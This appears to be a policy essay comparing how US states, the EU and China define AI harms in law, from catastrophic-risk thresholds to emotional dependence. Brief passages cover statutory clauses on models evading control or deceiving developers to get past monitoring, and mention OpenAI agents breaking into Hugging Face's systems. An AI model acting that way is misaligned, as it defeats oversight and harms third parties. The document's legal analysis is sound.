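It is hard to say who is responsible when a painter loses clients to AI. The developer built a system that makes pictures, the clients chose to use it, and perhaps none of them knew what the work meant to her. A grocer who closes his shop after a supermarket opens may suffer in the same way, and courts don't normally treat the supermarket as having wronged him. A questionnaire such as the ikigai-9 could indicate how the painter feels, but her answers would not show whether AI was the reason.

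The duty is the hardest part, because a government can't order anyone to give the painter a purpose. It could pay for art classes or help her find other work, but it could do both as unemployment measures, without mentioning ikigai.

The name "i-risk" matches "x-risk" and "s-risk", and Gerring notes that people remember terms more easily when they belong to a matching set. But he also thinks that a foreign word is less familiar than an everyday one, and that writers should coin a term only when no existing one will do. "Loss of purpose" would have been clear to any English speaker, though "purpose" may suggest a grand mission, while the Japanese word "ikigai" can refer to something as ordinary as a pet dog.

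The concept can draw attention to a loss that a list of injuries leaves out, and it could guide research if it were clearer what the concept covers. Deskilling would be more useful to a regulator, at least in workplaces, though even there it cannot yet support claims for compensation.

### Concept creep

A concept can lose its clear meaning over time. The sociologist Joel Best says this often happens in sociology. An analyst coins a term for a striking case and barely defines it, because the case seems to make the meaning obvious. Others then apply the term to cases that differ from the original, and it is hard to object because the term was never precisely defined.

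The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the phrase "concept creep" in 2016 for the gradual widening of what harm words mean. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate and repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. The term later expanded "vertically" to milder cases, such as single or unintentional acts, and "horizontally" to new kinds of cases, such as shunning a colleague at work. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that "safety" has widened in both directions.

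They start from safety science, in which a safe system is usually one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that "safety" in AI has crept horizontally, to include systemic injustice (such as biased hiring) and existential risk, and vertically, from severe psychological injury to milder effects on mood and emotional wellbeing.

Fearnley and Habli think this brings both benefits and drawbacks. Risk managers who accept the wider meaning consider more of the ways a system can hurt people, and how those harms combine. Developers may also have to state their claims more clearly. In several industries they write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" could mean free from crashes, discrimination or distress, a good safety case has to specify which.

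A broad definition of "safety" leads researchers to quarrel about what belongs in the field, and the word may come to cover too much to be useful. After an international summit on AI safety in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs. A vague concept also lets companies present a general improvement in a model as an improvement in safety.

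Fearnley and Habli warn that treating everything as a safety issue would make the concept of safety useless in practice, and that keeping too strictly to the old definition would miss real harms. They do not judge whether widening the definition has been good overall.

How far the meaning of "safety" has crept depends on the starting point. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the phrase "AI safety" has been focused on catastrophe since it was first used, which would make bias the later addition. Compared with safety in factories and aircraft, though, both existential risk and bias are new. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with safety in AI, so their evidence of change over time is less direct than the history of "bullying".

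A change in a term's meaning is much less troublesome for governance if somebody decides on it openly. When a legislature amends a definition, companies can read the new text and see when it takes effect. If the meaning drifts through conference papers and newspaper columns, a company may discover only during an investigation that its duties have grown. But a fixed meaning would also be a problem. Someone who thinks severe distress from a chatbot should always have counted as a safety issue will regard at least some of this drift as a correction.

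### Putting general lists into a sector's terms

A word can also mean different things in different places at the same time. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that general lists of AI harms are too general for a school or a hospital to use as they stand. The term "vernacularization" comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how communities adopt human rights and restate them in local terms. Kennedy and Vargas Campos distinguish this process, in which the community does the restating and can change the content, from translation, in which experts put an official doctrine into local words and the community receives it.

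Their example is education. Schools have their own norms about privacy, because pupils need to be able to make mistakes safely but accept more supervision than most adults would. Teachers' authority depends on pupils seeing it as fair. Pupils learn partly by watching one another, and many educators think the purpose of school is to change both pupils and society.

Kennedy and Vargas Campos then apply these norms to "misinformation", which general lists define roughly as false or misleading information that gives people false beliefs. For schools, they rename it "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms", and the consequences look more serious. A pupil who learns something false from an AI tutor may do badly in a test. She may build up a "learning debt" by missing material she needed, and later be poorly prepared for work. She may also trust her teacher less, and the teacher may get the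 blame for the software's mistake.

The rewritten version is easier to act on. Teachers already notice when a pupil falls behind, so the school has an indicator and can add a duty to check whether an AI tool is the cause. "Learning debt" would also be useful to anyone worried about deskilling, because it covers pupils who fail to gain a skill in the first place, and the usual definition of deskilling does not.

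Kennedy and Vargas Campos acknowledge that the process is resource-intensive and that communities researchers have treated badly may refuse to take part. They present their table of school harms as one plausible result and do not report that pupils or teachers helped write it. The table shows what a local version might look like, but it doesn't show that a community would produce it or find it useful.

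Local versions also make it harder to keep a meaning stable. If schools report learning debt and hospitals report deskilling, a ministry may not realise that both terms describe people who can't work without the software. Kennedy and Vargas Campos want local lists alongside general ones, which suggests a workable compromise. The ministry could keep a general heading such as "loss of skill" and let each sector decide what evidence belongs under it. It could then count how many sectors had a problem, but it could not sensibly add their figures together, since schools might count failed spelling tests and hospitals might count missed tumours.

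### Do the tests repeat the old bias?

A critic might say that the tests only restore the preference for hard impacts. They require agreement, a causal link and indicators, which closely match Swierstra's three conditions, so a concept such as ikigai risk was always likely to do badly. Officials could then treat its poor result as evidence that lost purpose doesn't matter.

A remark by Harding and Kirk-Giannini strengthens this objection. They say that AI safety research largely assumes that the outcome it studies is harmful and measurable, and that work questioning these assumptions often falls outside the field. If the same is true of government departments, a disputed effect may never reach the experts who could help settle the dispute.

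The strictest tests for a harm concept are best understood as limits on what a government may do to people, not as measures of how much a loss matters. Anyone facing a fine, whether a small charity with a chatbot or a large company, should be able to find out what they did wrong. A government that pays for research on loneliness or keeps a community hall open isn't accusing anybody, so it doesn't need to identify a culprit or set an exact threshold.

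This reply is convincing only if governments do those things. Money and staff may go mainly to problems that the law requires somebody to deal with, leaving very little for a concept that supports no duty. Legislatures could partly avoid this by creating less demanding duties. For example, they could require the developer of a very widely used assistant to let independent researchers study whether its users spend less time with other people. Lawmakers could agree to that without first agreeing that such a change would be bad, and the research might find no change.

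Some losses may be impossible to count or to trace to anyone, however good the research. People can still address them through ordinary politics. A town council can fund a choir because residents enjoy hearing it, without having to prove that an AI assistant caused the previous choir's members to leave.

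## Which harm concepts have become law?

A legislature that wants to regulate AI developers has to define the harm it is worried about. Three American states now define "catastrophic risk" in law, the European Union defines "systemic risk", and China's rules for human-like chatbots reflect a concern about emotional dependence.

### California's definition, clause by clause

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

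The outcome must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

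A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier-model developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

The law excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share value doesn't count as lost property either, so a product launch that cut a developer's market value by $20 billion would not be a catastrophe in the legal sense.

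The threshold of fifty people is far below Grey and Segerie's 800 million. The difference is reasonable, because a state has to plan for a poisoned reservoir as well as the collapse of civilisation. But anyone who reads that a developer has assessed its "catastrophic risks" needs to know which threshold it used.

The definition sets exact thresholds for severity but describes the required likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". A developer that saw a one in 10,000 chance each year of its model helping somebody kill 60 people couldn't tell from those words whether the risk qualified. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that an earlier version of the definition lacked "clear and objective thresholds", in a letter quoted in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). That criticism overlooked the numerical thresholds for severity but was fair about the rest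 of the definition. The group also objected that evasion of human control was too abstract. The law doesn't define evasion, and a model that ignores an instruction arguably evades its user's control, but this matters less because the incident must also threaten mass casualties or enormous losses.

The definition mainly determines what developers must document. A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The developer sets its own risk thresholds because the law doesn't specify how much risk is too much.

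### How 100 people became 50

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, in 2024. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed their recommendations for more transparency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the July 2025 version of the bill, which set its harm threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. By early September, the number was 50.

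The July bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law covers only harm from a single incident.

| Version | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial loss | How the harm must arise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's bill, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct involving a "dangerous capability" |
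| California's law, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it | A single incident in which the model does one of the listed things |

Although the lower number widened the definition, the new wording narrowed it. For example, if an AI agent stole $3 million a day from bank customers for a year, the total would be almost $1.1 billion. Under the July version, the thefts would probably have qualified as a scheme or course of conduct. Under the final law, a developer could argue that each theft was a separate incident and that none came close to $1 billion. The law doesn't define "incident", so a court might still treat the whole campaign as a single incident.

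The clause on cyberattacks also changed. The July bill included a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, while the final law covers an attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital, however many patients it killed, would no longer fit the clause if a criminal directed every step and used the model only to write the code.

An analysis dated 11 September by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists these amendments under the heading of opponents' concerns. The list includes narrower definitions, new exemptions, a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of independent audits. It omits the change from 100 people to 50, presumably because it covers only changes that narrowed the bill. The analysis also summarises the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", leaving out serious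 injuries. A reader relying on this summary would wrongly exclude a chemical leak that blinded 60 people and killed nobody.

The legislature also narrowed what developers must report after something has gone wrong. The law calls these events "critical safety incidents", and there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
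- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the July wording, a loss of control also counted if it damaged anyone's money or property. The difference would matter in a case like that of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. If the intrusion cost Hugging Face money, it might well have been reportable under the July wording as a loss of control. Under the final wording, without deaths, injuries or catastrophic losses, it would be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and the other conditions of the fourth kind applied.

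### Why a slow harm cannot qualify

Suppose that in the invented country, the assistant's advice contributed to 60 suicides over five years. That is more than 50 deaths, but they did not arise from a single incident, because different people died after different conversations. The assistant was talking to its users, as its developer intended, and did not help to build a weapon, attack a computer or evade anyone's control.

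Restoring the July wording would not be enough to include these deaths. Even if a court treated five years of conversations as one course of conduct, the bill required a dangerous capability, and its list did not include giving bad advice to unhappy people. A legislature would have to change both the timing requirement and that list.

The closed choirs fall outside the definition more simply, because nobody died and a choir is not property. The definition does not cover lost purpose, weaker skill or more uniform writing, whether they come suddenly or slowly. Although 51 broken legs could meet the threshold, lost purpose would not meet it even if a billion people found their lives pointless.

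The definition's narrow scope reflects a choice about the law's purpose. The legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and a rule for those dangers doesn't need to cover loneliness. Of the seven tests for a harm concept, this definition does best on agreement, because almost everyone thinks mass death is bad, and on duty, because the developer knows what it has to publish. California can still pass other laws about the harms this one leaves out.

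California's frontier AI law will not easily expand to cover more harms, because the state must regularly reconsider which companies the law applies to, but not which harms it covers. Each year, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider, for example, whether a company could tell in advance that the definition covers it, and whether outsiders could check. The department does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

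### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 with a different term, "critical harm". *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, by the law firm Hunton, reports that the term meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from causes that included chemical weapons. The act went further than California's by banning developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

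New York then replaced that text before it took effect. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The Assembly's version of the bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, defines "catastrophic risk" almost exactly as California does, including the single incident and the exclusions. The amendment removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, it also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

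New York halved its threshold but made the consequences of crossing it much milder. The old act barred a developer from selling a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which gave the developer a reason to argue that its model did not. The new act may require nothing more of a developer that openly reports a high risk and has followed its own framework.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two states' laws, and the enacted text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports this. The three laws differ more in the duties they impose.

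| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time allowed if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require independent safety audits. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework, so a company that follows a weak framework could still pass.

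A shared definition lets developers do one assessment for three states and lets officials compare reports. It also gives "catastrophic risk" an unusually stable meaning for a new legal term. But the three states' agreement is weak evidence that 50 people in a single incident is the right test, because two of them modelled their laws on California's and so copied any gaps in its definition.

### Europe's wide definition and its four fixed risks

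The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a ...".

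Almost any effect discussed in the debate about AI could count as an effect on the society as a whole, including more uniform writing and people's loss of trust in their own judgement. If the invented country belonged to the EU, its assistant, which 60% of adults use daily, would easily have the necessary reach. It would be harder to show that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A small, cheap model can probably make business letters sound alike as well as a large one can. If so, the uniformity comes from how many people use the assistant, not from how advanced it is, and a developer could argue that the risk falls outside the definition.

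Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in its chapter on safety and security, sets out two ways for a risk to require full assessment. First, the developer lists risks that could be systemic, studies their nature and sources, and decides which of them really are systemic for its model. Second, it must always include four specified risks, whatever it concludes about the others:

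- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

Three of the four closely resemble California's list. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is softer but still limited to strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. An assistant that slowly makes everyone write in the same style wouldn't qualify, because that effect isn't aimed at changing anyone's mind.

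Appendix 1 of the Code gives developers a longer list to consider when they look for other systemic risks. The list includes risks to public mental health, freedom of expression, democratic processes and the environment, and risks from concentration of power. Its examples do not include loss of purpose, skill or cultural variety, though the general heading "risks to society as a whole" could cover all three.

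A risk on the longer list can mean much less work for a developer than one of the four. For each risk it identifies as systemic, a developer following the European Commission's code must write scenarios, gather evidence, test the model, estimate the risk and keep monitoring it after release. The developer must also decide whether the risk is acceptable and reduce it if it isn't. A developer can skip these steps for public mental health, which is on the longer list, if it concludes in good faith that its model poses no systemic risk there, but it can't skip them for cyberattacks, which are among the four.

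One sensible reason for such a division is that developers can test before release whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but nobody can test then whether it will cause choirs to close. But the division also means that the Act's wide definition has less effect than its wording suggests, and in practice Europe requires the most work on dangers that California also recognises.

Officials have some room under the Code to change this without a new law. A developer drawing up its list must consider relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. If the office published good evidence that heavy use of assistants was weakening users' ties with other people, developers would have to consider it. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess. An official could cite this principle against a developer that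 dismissed a slow harm only because the data were poor, but the principle wouldn't be enough to show that the harm was systemic.

European rules cover psychological harm more readily once it has happened to someone. A developer that follows the Code must report serious harm to even one person's mental or physical health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. It would not have to report the case of the woman in the invented country who can't decide without the assistant whether to change jobs, because indecision is not a serious illness. If she became severely depressed and her doctor linked this to the assistant, the developer might have to report it.

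Reporting still works better for a crisis than for a gradual decline, which leaves no single event to report. The European Commission's code calls for developers to keep records in advance, because the information behind a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost before anyone looks for it. Those records should help investigators reconstruct how one user became ill, but they won't help much when a million users have each become slightly lonelier.

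### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act also bans some uses of AI. One ban, in force since February 2025, covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is far above California's maximum.

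The ban treats slow harm differently than SB 53 does. A recital, an introductory passage that explains the law's purpose, mentions harms that "may be accumulated over time". An assistant that drained a pensioner's savings through a hundred small purchases could therefore be illegal even if no single purchase did much damage. The recital also mentions psychological harm, alongside physical and financial harm.

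But the law covers only manipulation or exploitation, and most worries about AI and culture involve neither. If the assistant in the invented country told lonely users that their friends disliked them, so that they would talk to it more, regulators would have a strong case. They would not have to show that the developer intended this, because the ban covers a distorting effect as well as a distorting aim. The developer could still argue that the technique was not "purposefully" manipulative. If users left their clubs only because the assistant was good company, the loss would be the same but the ban would not apply.

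The phrase "significant harm" in European law leaves regulators to judge how much harm is enough, a question that a numerical threshold would largely settle in advance. It also lets them consider harms that nobody had thought of when the law was written. Users in Europe therefore have a somewhat better chance that the law covers what happens to them, though developers have less certainty than they do under California's numerical threshold.

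### Emotional dependence in China and California

China has gone further than either in trying to regulate emotional dependence itself. In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures on AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

The draft approached dependence from several directions:

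- Companies were not to make replacing users' social lives, controlling their psychology or causing addiction a goal of their designs.
- They had to assess users' emotions and how dependent users had become, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction.
- They had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.
- A person had to take over the conversation if a user explicitly talked of suicide.
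- Children needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.
- Services could not imitate the relatives of elderly users.

The draft was open for comment, so these clauses show what the regulator wanted, not what companies must now do. They are still the most detailed attempt by a large country to create legal duties concerning emotional dependence, and they show which parts of this are easy and which are hard.

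Under the rule about design goals, an inspector wouldn't have to prove that a chatbot had caused anyone's loneliness, and could look instead for company documents showing that its designers had set out to replace users' friends. But the rule could miss chatbots that have this effect without anyone intending it. A developer that aimed only to make its product pleasant and helpful could have millions of dependent users and no documents showing that it wanted them to be dependent.

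The two-hour reminder is easy to apply because software can track time, but time spent is a poor indicator of dependence. Someone with many friends would get the reminder if she spent three hours planning her wedding with a chatbot, but a user who chats for only 20 minutes a night and has nobody else to talk to would never get it.

Assessing dependence directly would identify more of the right people, but a company would have to monitor its users' moods closely. Many people would consider that monitoring itself a harm, particularly if they had told the chatbot things they had told nobody else. The company would also learn which users were most attached to its product, and a dishonest company would want that information.

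The *South China Morning Post* reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba were to disable human-like custom agents as the measures were about to take effect. This is evidence that the measures changed what companies offered, but not that regulators enforced them or that users became less dependent. Some users may have found companionship elsewhere, and others may have lost the only companionship they had. Trials of how chatbots affect loneliness are better evidence of the effects on users.

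California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, was signed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and some other tools.

The definition describes an emotional relationship, but most of the duties address more specific dangers. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. They must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide or self-harm, including referring users to crisis services. If they know a user is a child, they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images, and at least every three hours they must remind the child that the chatbot is not human and to take a break. From July 2027, they must report yearly to the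 state on their crisis referrals.

An earlier version of SB 243 came closer to regulating dependence. It would have required operators to prevent chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use to keep people playing. The legislature removed this requirement. The enacted law protects suicidal users much better than lonely ones. When an adult is emotionally dependent on a chatbot but not in danger, the operator has no duty beyond the general notice.

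Unlike SB 53, SB 243 lets people sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation if they suffer an actual injury because an operator broke the law. The operator's duty is clear enough to enforce this way, since a court can check whether it had a crisis procedure and whether the chatbot followed it. A right to sue over dependence would require a court to decide when a comforting habit had become an injury.

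The conductor in the invented country has talked to the assistant every evening since her choir closed. Under California's chatbot law, she would get at most a notice that she is talking to a machine. China's draft would have required the developer to find out whether she was becoming dependent and to step in if she was. If she values the conversations and still sees her family, she might reasonably prefer California's approach, though her daughter might prefer China's.

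### Two names for the same talks

Governments agree even less on terms when they negotiate with one another. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported that month. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. Reuters reported that China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement a day later, although it said it valued Washington's use of the other name.

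As a name for the talks between China and the United States, "superintelligence" suggests loss of control and new weapons, while "AI" also covers the chatbots that Chinese teenagers and American pensioners already use. If an AI agent broke into a bank in either country, officials would have a reason to use the incident channel under either name. Growing dependence on chatbots would fit on the agenda of a dialogue about AI, but an American negotiator who raised it in talks about superintelligence might have to justify its relevance. The difference may still be only diplomatic, since negotiators can discuss whatever they like under either name.

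## How did earlier harms to culture and wellbeing fare in law?

Long before chatbots existed, governments had to deal with harms that are hard to count. Since the 1940s, lawyers and diplomats have tried to protect languages, rituals and people's attachment to the places where they live. Some attempts led to duties that somebody could check, but the most ambitious one failed almost completely.

### Cultural genocide

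Raphael Lemkin, a Polish lawyer who had fled the German invasion, coined the word "genocide" in his 1944 book *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*. He used it to mean a coordinated attack on everything that allows a nation to exist as a nation. Mass killing was one method, but he also listed attacks on a group's politics, economy, religion and culture, such as banning its language in schools.

The first draft of a treaty against genocide partly followed him. The UN Secretariat's experts divided the crime into physical, biological and cultural forms, according to the drafting history accompanying the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. In spring 1948, a committee of seven states rewrote the draft and gave cultural genocide a separate article. The article covered any deliberate act intended to destroy the language, religion or culture of a national,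 racial or religious group. Its examples included banning the group's language in schools or in print, and destroying its libraries, monuments or places of worship.

This definition was quite precise for a harm to culture, since an investigator could check whether the police had closed a printing press. States would have had to punish those responsible, and a prosecutor would have had to prove their intent.

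The committee's commentary, published by the United Nations, sets out both sides of the argument over cultural genocide. Supporters said a group could be eliminated either by killing its members or by leaving them alive and abolishing what makes them a group. Opponents replied that only physical genocide had the exceptional horror that had revolted humanity. They also thought that it would be hard to define the limits of cultural genocide, and that human rights and minority rights were a better way to protect culture.

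According to United Nations records from the time, the chairman feared that including cultural genocide in the main definition would make the treaty harder to adopt, because many governments opposed the idea. The committee put cultural genocide in a separate article, partly so that governments could state their views on it more easily. They could also remove that article without changing the rest of the treaty.

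The General Assembly's legal committee removed the article on cultural genocide from the draft genocide treaty in October 1948, by 25 votes to 16 with 4 abstentions. On 9 December, the Soviet Union asked the full Assembly to restore it. The UN General Assembly's *Hundred and seventy-ninth plenary meeting* (1948) records that delegates rejected the proposal by 31 votes to 14, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Canada and Australia were among those that voted against it, while China, Pakistan, the Philippines and the Soviet bloc were among those that voted for it. India argued that cultural genocide was not commensurate with physical genocide, as the Gisborne Herald's *UNANIMOUS VOTE OF UNO ASSEMBLY TO BAN GENOCIDE* (1948) reported. China's delegate thought cultural genocide was in some ways worse, because it was less visible and could deprive a whole people of its language.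 The Assembly then approved the treaty without the article, by 56 votes to none.

These votes are poor evidence of what delegates thought about culture. Several countries that voted against the article ruled colonies or were pressing Indigenous peoples to assimilate. The Soviet Union, which wanted the article, had deported entire peoples from their homelands a few years earlier. The treaty kept only one act from the cultural category, the forcible transfer of children to another group. Removing the rest may have been necessary to get a treaty everyone would accept, but the Assembly never voted on a treaty that included the article, so nobody can know.

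The term "cultural genocide" remained useful for drawing attention, although no international court can convict anyone of it. In 2015, Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission used it to describe the country's policy towards Indigenous peoples, including the residential schools that took children from their families.

Even the full article would have been little help against most of the cultural harms people expect from AI, because it required an intention to destroy a culture. Memetic capture, for example, could happen without anyone intending it.

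### Intangible cultural heritage

In 2003, UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, adopted the Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage. It protects practices, knowledge and skills, such as songs, rituals and crafts, that communities recognise as part of their heritage and pass down through generations. More than 180 states have joined.

The convention sets duties for states but no punishments. Each state must take measures to keep the heritage in its territory alive, draw up at least one inventory of it, and report regularly on what it has done. UNESCO also keeps international lists, including one for practices that need urgent help. The main list includes the song and dance celebrations of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania.

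Under this definition, the main evidence that a practice matters is that a community says it does. An official doesn't have to judge a song's quality or prove that somebody damaged it. The definition also allows heritage to change, since communities constantly recreate it. A choir can add a verse without losing protection. The definition excludes practices that conflict with human rights.

In return, the convention lacks almost everything a court would need. It sets no threshold for how much loss is too much, and communities can't use it to sue a company whose product draws their singers away. Several provisions only require states to "endeavour" to do something. A government could list a hundred songs and file every report on time, and people could still stop singing them. The large number of members shows that governments find these duties acceptable, but not that the duties work.

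### Non-economic loss

In the early 1990s, before the UN's climate treaty was complete, small island states began asking for help with the damage from climate change. Negotiators set up a work programme on "loss and damage" in 2010, and in 2012 they asked for more work on losses that have no market price. The treaty's secretariat published a technical paper on such losses in 2013.

That paper treats non-economic losses as losses of things that people don't commonly buy and sell. Its examples include territory, cultural heritage, Indigenous knowledge and identity, but also human life and health. The category is therefore broader than soft impacts, because it includes hard impacts such as death by drowning. Defining these losses by what they are not lets negotiators include identity and place without a theory of either, but it gives officials no guidance on what to look for.

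The Paris Agreement of 2015 lists non-economic losses among eight areas in which countries may cooperate. It gives no particular country a duty to prevent or repair them, and it sets no standard of evidence. Rich countries also insisted that the decision adopting the agreement state that the article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation.

Governments agreed in 2022 to create a fund for loss and damage, and its rules mention non-economic losses. The term "non-economic losses" at first created no obligations, but it eventually helped determine what money could be used for. However, contributions to the fund are voluntary, and it is still much harder to estimate the cost of a lost burial ground than that of a new bridge.

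### *Daniel Billy v Australia*

Opponents of recognizing cultural genocide in law had recommended human rights law as the better place to protect culture. In 1966, the UN adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose Article 27 protects the right of people in ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities to enjoy their own culture. In May 2019, eight people from four low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, off northern Australia, used Article 27 in a complaint about climate change on behalf of themselves and six of their children.

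*Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2023) contains the decision that the UN Human Rights Committee reached in July 2022. The islanders reported that the sea had risen by about 0.6 cm a year between 1993 and 2010, nearly twice the global average. They said that salt water had ruined traditional gardens, and that a tidal surge on the island of Masig had destroyed family graves and scattered the remains. They also said that their most important ceremonies had meaning only on their own land.

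Australia answered that climate change has innumerable causes around the world, that nobody could trace the islanders' losses to Australia's actions, and that Article 27 doesn't protect against slow, future risks. The islanders replied that by this reasoning they could complain only once their land and culture were gone.

The Committee reached different conclusions about the three main rights at issue.

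| Right | Breach? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life (Article 6) | No | The islanders had not shown damage to their health or a foreseeable threat to their lives, and Australia still had time to protect or relocate them |
| Private life, family and home (Article 17) | Yes | Australia had not protected their homes and way of life adequately, or explained why it took so long to build sea walls |
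| Minority culture (Article 27) | Yes | The delay threatened their ability to maintain their way of life and pass it on to their children |

The islanders' claim about culture succeeded, while their claim about life failed. Given the usual preference for hard impacts, one would expect the opposite. The islanders could describe graves and gardens they had already lost, but the danger to their lives was still in the future.

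The Committee avoided the hardest causal question, whether Australia had caused the sea to rise, by asking whether Australia had acted in time to protect the islanders. A state must protect people even from serious and foreseeable interference that it didn't cause, and islanders had been raising this danger since the 1990s. The Committee could look at when the sea walls were built, so it did not have to measure how much culture remained on Masig.

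The evidence came largely from the islanders' own descriptions and a report by an Australian government agency. Australia left several important claims unanswered, including the claim that the islanders could not practise their culture on the mainland. A government that disputed every such claim might be harder to find at fault.

The islanders had also asked for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, but the Committee based both breaches on Australia's failure to adapt. One member, Gentian Zyberi, agreed with the result but thought the Committee should have linked the protection of culture more clearly to cutting emissions, since adaptation will eventually become impossible without those cuts. Another member, Carlos Gómez Martínez, dissented. He asked how the Committee could find Australia's measures insufficient to protect culture when it could not find them insufficient to protect life. One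 possible answer is that a seawall built ten years late may still save lives but can't restore a graveyard. He also objected that the Committee never said what more Australia should have done. That objection is harder to answer, because another government could not tell from the decision how quickly it has to build.

Gavouneli's *Introductory Note to Views Adopted by the Committee Under Art. 5(4)* describes this as the first time the Committee found a state in breach for failing to act on the effects of climate change. The Committee told Australia to compensate the islanders, consult them about their needs and continue protecting the islands. However, no court can enforce the Committee's views. In its reply, the Australian Government (2023) acknowledged "deeply meaningful impacts on culture and ritual", though it had earlier maintained that the islanders had yet to suffer any harm.

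### Solastalgia and the Bulga mine

The Australian philosopher Glenn Albrecht coined "solastalgia" in the early 2000s for the distress, similar to homesickness, that people feel when their home environment changes while they still live there. He developed the idea partly from talking to people in the Hunter Valley in New South Wales, where open-cut coal mines had transformed the landscape.

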